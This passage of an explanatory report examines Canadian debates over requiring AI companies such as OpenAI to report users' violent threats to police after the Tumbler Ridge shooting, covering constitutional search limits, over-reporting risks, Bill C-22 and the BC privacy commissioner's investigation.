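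The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, warns that responses to Tumbler Ridge may violate the constitutional right to protection from unreasonable search. That right limits the state, so a company that scans its own service and volunteers what it finds usually doesn't infringe it. If a law orders the company to search everyone's conversations and report the results, the company begins to look like an agent of the police. Lior raises the same concern under the American Constitution. The American law on child sexual abuse material requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it, which reduces the problem. A law on violent threats could do the same, but companies could then avoid reporting by not looking, which is also the weakness of Lior's narrow duty.

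The record of the same American law supports a more practical objection, that companies would report too many people. Research that Cheon and colleagues cite found poor-quality reports and overloaded police, even though illegal images are far easier to recognize than a sincere threat. A company will report harmless users, such as novelists writing violent scenes, if it faces a penalty for missing an attacker and none for reporting someone harmless.

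Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM that Canada could pass a reporting law, but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". Laidlaw told paNOW that she favoured a narrow law that protects users' privacy but makes companies tell police when they have a deep concern about safety. According to the Journal, at least some of OpenAI's staff had a deep concern in June 2025, but its leaders did not share it. Such a law would therefore need to specify whose concern triggers the duty to report.

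### Canadian bills and inquiries

In February 2026, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach. He told reporters the government needed to know "what conversations are taking place that law enforcement is currently blind to". The government also reconvened an expert panel on online harms from Justin Trudeau's time as prime minister. Laidlaw, a member of the earlier panel, told The Logic that the subject was "incredibly delicate" because a government could appropriately put only so much into law.

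Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, followed in March, but as introduced it did not require AI companies to report troubling behaviour, according to Global News. It would make it easier for police to find out who is behind an online account by letting them act on reasonable suspicion instead of reasonable belief, as the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms explains. It could also make service providers keep metadata, the records of when and how people communicate. It would not have helped in June 2025, because police can't ask about an account they don't know exists. Anandasangaree, the public safety minister, said the bill was not about surveillance of ordinary Canadians, but it has made privacy advocates more suspicious of a reporting law, since the two together would increase both what companies report and what police can demand.

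British Columbia's privacy commissioner has gone further than Parliament in questioning OpenAI about this case. In February, the office asked the company for its policies and for details of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, according to The Canadian Press, so the office opened an investigation in June. In September it issued an order, which OpenAI is now challenging in court. The joint findings that Canadian privacy regulators published in May came from a separate investigation that began well before the shooting.

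The commissioner is mainly examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, including whether those replies could influence behaviour. The documents might show how OpenAI applied its referral threshold, but the investigation is not set up to decide what the threshold should be.
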